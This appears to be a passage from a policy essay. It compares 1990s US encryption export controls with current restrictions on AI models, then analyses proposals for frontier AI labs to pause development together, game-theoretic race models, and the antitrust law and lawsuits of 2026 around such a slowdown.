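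More seriously, the survey counted a product with ten users the same as one with ten million, so it can't show how much of the withheld American supply foreign products had replaced. Most of the products also only provided security, whereas American companies built encryption into software that people already used. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption.

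The quality of foreign encryption products was also disputed. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that officials first denied these products existed, then called them no good after studies found hundreds. The National Research Council read brochures for some of them and found serious flaws, including a British product that accepted a one-character key. But it had no reason to think that American security products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products about equal.

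The German company Brokat is better evidence of leakage than the total. It started in 1994 and won customers by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software, according to a US government advisory panel that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in at most 10 percent of its revenue, so the export restrictions had helped it enter a much larger business.

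Brokat sold software that added 128-bit encryption to American browsers exported with weaker encryption, so it didn't have to build a better browser. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar product. Foreign companies could therefore replace the one feature that the US government was withholding, while customers kept the rest of the American product.

In September 1998 the United States let its companies sell encryption of any strength to banks in 46 countries. The earlier restriction had helped Brokat, a competitor of those companies, but lifting it evidently didn't drive Brokat out of the market. In May 1999 Brokat reported that its quarterly sales had more than doubled in a year, though internet banking was growing quickly anyway.

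### Estimates of lost sales

Estimates of what the controls cost American companies varied enormously. The National Research Council lists several. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) and *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) give the low and high figures from a later study.

| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
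|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Revenue at risk in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion | Encryption sales at risk in 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion | Sales of associated computer systems at risk in 2000 |
| Economic Strategy Institute | $35–96 billion | Losses over five years |

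Much of the variation in estimated losses comes from different assumptions about what customers did when they couldn't get strong encryption from an American company. The Computer Systems Policy Project, which American computer makers had founded during the chip dispute, assumed that customers bought about $10 of other equipment for every $1 of encryption. The loss in 2000 would be $33–66 billion if every such customer bought the whole system elsewhere, but $6–12 billion if only one in ten did and the rest bought just the encryption elsewhere. Brokat's customers kept their American browsers, which suggests the lower range is closer to the actual loss.

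Even when export controls do cause a lost sale, its value overstates the cost to the country, because workers and capital can usually produce something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* puts the cost of US export controls in general at between $500 million and $14 billion in recent years, excluding any effect on long-run growth. The Economic Strategy Institute's high estimate is about $19 billion a year for encryption alone. That looks too high, although the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing.

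The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It was confident only that the market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, and it expected that figure to grow.

### The security agencies' case for delay

Intelligence officials told the National Research Council that, whatever they did, they would gradually lose access to communications as strong encryption spread, and that the export controls were meant to slow this loss. Licensing also gave the NSA a detailed look at new products before foreign customers got them.

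In June 1999 Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, was still defending the controls. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (1999), she told senators that many of the world's communications were unencrypted and that foreign products were often less widely used and less secure than reported. The NSA had an interest in this view, but Lotus had partly agreed with it. In its 1996 explanation, the company called the controls a success by one important measure, since no encryption system was in mass use worldwide.

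The National Research Council also concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because American companies dominated world software sales and few foreign companies offered built-in encryption. It is hard to say how much the controls slowed it. Few Americans used encryption either, so weak demand probably explains some of the low use abroad. But the controls had also weakened the products Americans used, so American use doesn't show what demand would have been without them.

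Delaying the spread of encryption was valuable to the NSA even if some of its targets obtained it anyway. Major powers already had their own unbreakable systems. The agency needed most other people to keep communicating without encryption, and even weak encryption would have interfered with its surveillance if enough people used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select the messages worth recording, which is much harder if they are scrambled. The National Research Council similarly argued that two copies abroad of PGP, a free email encryption program, were no threat to national security, but that 20 million might be.

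An encryption control could therefore tolerate far more leakage than a restriction meant to keep an AI model away from hackers.

### How the controls ended

The courts threatened the controls but never struck them down. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A district court held in 1996 that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and an appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999. That June, the Justice Department told senators that the rules remained in force, even for Bernstein's own software. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government then changed the rules and the rehearing never took place.

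Another court had dismissed a suit by Philip Karn. The State Department had let Karn export a book containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. The distinction had some logic, since typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors, but it made the policy easy to ridicule.

The US government also tried to bring foreign suppliers under similar limits. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, agreed that governments could review exports of mass-market encryption above 64 bits. But each country applied the agreement as it saw fit. Reports that ECHELON, an American and British interception network, was spying on commercial communications then alarmed European governments. In June 2000 the European Union decided to end controls on encryption exports between its members and to close partners.

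The US government gave way on encryption exports in the second half of 1999. In June the Commerce Department opposed a Senate bill to loosen the controls, and William Reinsch, who ran its export administration, said that parts of the bill went further than the government would consider. Fourteen weeks later Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would largely stop determining whether a product could be exported. New rules issued on 14 January 2000 let companies export retail encryption products of any key length after a single review.

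The foreign supply of encryption software can't have changed enough in 14 weeks to explain why the administration changed the export rules. Diffie and Landau point to a House bill that had passed five committees and was heading for a vote, and note that Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have reduced its control.

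The survey of foreign products probably mattered more as an argument in Congress than as a measure of lost business. Senator John Kerry, who had been cautious about loosening the controls, cited it the day it came out and said he had changed his mind. Growing online commerce gave companies and politicians a stronger reason to care about the controls. The government also wanted to buy commercial software with good security, which its own controls discouraged companies from making.

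Officials kept some of the controls they wanted. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists review before sale, reporting after export and licences for sales to foreign governments. The government had 30 days to review a retail product, after which the company could ship it if it had heard nothing. The review period for AI models in the June 2026 order is also 30 days. In both cases, the government could still review new products after it had stopped holding products back.

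### Encryption software and AI models

Encryption software was much easier for outsiders to make than leading AI models are, though both can be sold worldwide. The National Research Council thought foreign competitors were more likely to emerge in software than in traditional manufacturing because software needed less capital. Philip Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP without previous experience in cryptography. Training a leading AI model takes a lot of money and scarce chips, so far fewer outsiders can do it, and a government can slow them further by restricting access to the chips.

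Companies outside the US could also catch up completely in encryption. The algorithms were public and few customers needed anything stronger than 128-bit keys, so a Finnish product could be as good as any American one. Demand for more capable AI models has no such limit yet, so a company that matches last year's best model may still be well behind this year's.

Enforcement is also easier for closed models because customers don't hold a copy. Anyone who took one copy of an encryption program abroad could make any number of others. Open-weight models, including the Chinese ones, spread as easily as PGP did.

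## Proposals for labs to pause together, and the antitrust question

By the end of June 2026, while the US government was still restricting Anthropic's newest models, the company had publicly offered to go much further. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to slow or pause development if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause could cover training as well as release, and the labs would arrange it with each other. But an agreement among competitors to hold back products is one of the things American antitrust law most clearly forbids.

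### How a coordinated pause would work

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which one lab's failed safety test triggers a pause at several labs. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models.
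3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work once they meet set safety thresholds.

Without the scheme, a lab whose model failed a test for building cyberweapons would fall behind its rivals while it fixed the problem, so it would have a reason to play down the result. Under the scheme, rivals with similar models stop as well. But each lab may then have to stop because another lab's model failed, which gives all of them a reason to prefer easy tests.

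Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other labs | High |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that all the labs use | Uncertain |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter calling on labs to voluntarily pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

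The mutual auditor resembles the hub in a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The labs sign no contract with each other, but each promises to stop when the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed. That promise could supply the rim, meaning the agreement among the competitors themselves, because one lab's conduct then determines what the others may sell.

Anthropic wanted a pause to include well-resourced labs in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a pause.

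### Why labs might cut corners to win

The classic model of the problem is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). Each team has an ability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance that the AI is safe equals the winner's level of care.

Suppose two teams know that their abilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and each values only its own success. If the stronger team chooses a care level of 0.5, it scores 0.3 (ability minus care), and the weaker team can beat it with a care level just under 0.3. The stronger team is secure only if it lowers its care to 0.2. It then scores 0.6, which its rival can match only by taking no care, making disaster certain. The stronger team therefore wins with a care level of 0.2, which carries an 80 percent chance of disaster.

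More teams raise the risk of disaster because the best two are likely to be closer in ability. If abilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. Less hostility between teams lowers the risk. If each team in the first example valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the stronger team could choose a care level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60 percent.

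*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in the race to artificial general intelligence, a shared danger may not deter a lab that expects its rival to press ahead. If a disaster would hurt the lab equally whoever caused it, that harm cancels out when the lab compares going first with going second, and the lab acts on its fear of losing the race.

Penalties can change whether companies choose safe or unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a race game by Domingos and Han from two companies to more. Each company makes this choice in every round. Unsafe development earns more in that round but adds to the company's risk. The company with the most progress at the end wins a prize of 100, and companies that tie share it.

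Suppose two companies are about to tie for a prize worth 100, and one could win outright with a single unsafe round that carries a 20 percent risk of losing the prize. The unsafe round would raise that company's expected prize from 50 to 80, so a fine of more than 30 would deter it. But fines can also slow useful work. Han and colleagues (2021) compared fines with rewards for safe developers and found that rewards could avoid this problem.

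### When labs would slow down without a penalty

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can watch and respond to each other, unlike in a one-off race. Safety research advances at a steady speed that neither firm controls. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

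With a constant disaster rate once capability is ahead of safety, both firms can keep pacing only if that rate is at least

(1 − g)(α − β).

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed, α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. The formula equals the profit growth the firms give up by pacing.

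With g=0.5, α=0.8 and β=0.5, profits grow at 30 percent a year if both firms race and 15 percent if both pace. The firms will pace only if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 15 percent a year. This threshold is so high because they count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a lower risk.

Above (1 − g)α, or 40 percent a year in this example, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between 15 and 40 percent, the firms could both race or both pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. A scheme like Alaga and Schuett's could do the most good in this range, because labs might keep to it without a penalty once they trusted it, whereas below 15 percent they would break it.

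Making AI less dangerous can therefore backfire. If researchers cut the disaster rate from 20 to 10 percent a year, two firms that had been pacing safely would start to race, and their annual chance of disaster would rise from zero to almost 10 percent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a related problem in international races, where safer technology can lead rivals to take more risk. Faster safety research has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If g rises to 0.8, firms are willing to pace at a disaster rate of only 6 percent.

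### Why a limit on release leaves the race running

A lab can keep training while it withholds a model, so its rivals may not learn how far it has got until it releases something. When Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model, a firm can race in secret and build a lead it can keep before its rival notices and responds.

The table applies their formula to the same example, assuming that firms discount future profit at 50 percent a year. The rate is high because, in the model, it must exceed the growth rate of profit.

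| Disaster rate while racing, per year | Longest delay before release at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 10% | Pacing never holds |
| 20% | 7 months |
| 25% | 16 months |
| 30% | 27 months |
| 45% | Any delay |

Suppose labs normally release a model three months after building it, and a government makes them wait another six. At a disaster rate of 20 percent, the labs could have sustained pacing under a three-month delay but not a nine-month one. So a limit on release alone can make the development race harder to stop, although this result assumes the delay is permanent, and a real restriction might be brief.

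The model also assumes that an AI system creates no risk until its developer releases it. This makes limits on release look better, because it leaves out the risk from models used inside a lab. Anthropic's main worry in its offer to pause was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. This would happen inside the labs, so a restriction that didn't cover internal use would do little to slow it.

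Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs let outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow their internal progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded almost the opposite, that teams take more risk when they know more about each other's abilities. This is probably because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond, so they learn only how close the race is. Labs can respond, so evaluators are likely to help if the other labs act on their findings.

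### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their purpose. Agreements to restrict output usually fall in this group, and a contract to pause AI development could closely resemble one. A lab that decides to stop on its own faces little risk under Section 1 because it has made no agreement.

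In his 2026 article, Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defection, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a good defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because a disaster would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with them. An auditor who ran objective tests would also help the labs argue for the rule of reason. But their lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

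In the withholding game, antitrust liability is a penalty for cooperating. If two labs each earn 10 a period when both hold back and 6 when both release, expected damages of 4 a period for each lab would remove the benefit of cooperation. The labs also couldn't rely on a court to enforce an illegal contract against a lab that broke it. A lab that wanted to leave could report the others, as Rhône-Poulenc did in the methionine cartel.

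### Acting at the government's request

A lab does not break antitrust law by pausing when a law requires it to, but a government request gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. The Supreme Court held that this gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had provided a formal way to get an exemption under the National Industrial Recovery Act and they had not used it.

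The same question came up when the State Department persuaded Japanese and European steelmakers to limit their exports to the United States. A consumer group sued, and in 1973 a district judge wrote that the president could not exempt the steelmakers from antitrust law. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), an appeals court upheld the president's power to seek the limits but set aside the judge's view on antitrust because the group had dropped that claim. Congress then gave the steelmakers immunity in the Trade Act of 1974, which suggests that the government's request had not clearly protected them.

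The Japanese carmakers were safer from antitrust liability in 1981 because MITI gave them orders. The US Attorney General's letter that year treated those orders as compulsion by their own government. OpenAI could not easily have claimed compulsion over its June preview, because the government had only requested it, but without an agreement with Anthropic it probably didn't need that defence.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives the government a way to protect a joint pause. Companies have a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. The Attorney General must first find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the companies' meetings. A pause to prevent attacks on power grids or hospitals might qualify if the administration wanted it.

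Immunity from American antitrust law would not protect labs abroad. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined 14 ways AI companies could cooperate and the problems each might raise, mainly under European Union law.

### The September slowdown and the consumers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

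Amodei wrote that the labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they accuse the labs of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The consumers cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the labs knew the risk. They also argue that a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and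 Google made illegal deal*.

The damages could be large even if each customer lost little. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for a year, the total would be $240 million, and triple damages would be $720 million.

The case appears weak in two ways. Executives can endorse the same idea without agreeing to act on it, and the talks Lehane confirmed may have covered testing rather than the speed of development. The consumers also have to show that they lost something, which may be difficult because both Anthropic and OpenAI released new leading models in November. But the suit came six days after Amodei's essay, so labs now know that public talk of a joint slowdown can quickly lead to a lawsuit.

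### Whether labs should get an exemption

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on when competitors may work together. They asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026 and extended the deadline to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). The agencies seem not to have issued new guidelines by mid-November, when contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether labs needed clearer guidance.

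Even the old guidelines would not have helped much. They offered a "safety zone" to competitors whose combined market share was no more than 20 percent, or to joint research projects with at least three independent rivals. The leading labs together would probably have met neither condition. New guidance could be more generous, but it would not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing.

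Existing law protects shared research better than a shared pause. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the sale or distribution of products. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to exempt labs that exchange information or assistance about dangerous models. The bill would help a lab warn its rivals about a failed test, but it might not cover an agreement between them to stop work.

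Supporters of an exemption say legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation even when the labs would win in court. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Felstead wants a narrow exemption for pauses triggered by specific safety findings, with a time limit and outside review.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the labs went further and approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*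 (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, though a leading lab can also be sincere.

The critics' worry is reasonable, because an antitrust exemption would let labs agree to hold back models but would not punish a lab that broke the agreement. The exemption would be enough on its own only if the labs already did better by holding back together, and firms in that position are also the most likely to form a cartel.

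Labs could gain from pausing together because they avoid a disaster, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or because they can charge more. An antitrust exemption could try to allow only the first kind of gain. It could require that an independent test trigger each pause, set an end date and forbid the labs to discuss prices or customers. Regulators could also watch whether the labs raised the prices of their older models during a pause.

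Much safety work probably needs no antitrust exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room to coordinate under existing law than the debate about a waiver suggests. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. The case for an exemption is strongest for a pause, but a law requiring labs to stop would also solve the antitrust problem, and it would bind labs that didn't want to join.

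### The lawsuit to stop five developers

A court could also order labs to stop. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new AI models. The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

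A judge may well hesitate to halt most of an industry under a general business law. If the groups won, the result would be close to the legally required version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The five labs would have to stop training models as well as releasing them, and they would not break antitrust law by obeying. But the court would have to find a way to check what the labs were doing internally, and Chinese labs could carry on.

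Evidence that the labs are already slowing down together would help them in the November lawsuit, but the consumers who sued in September could use the same evidence against them.
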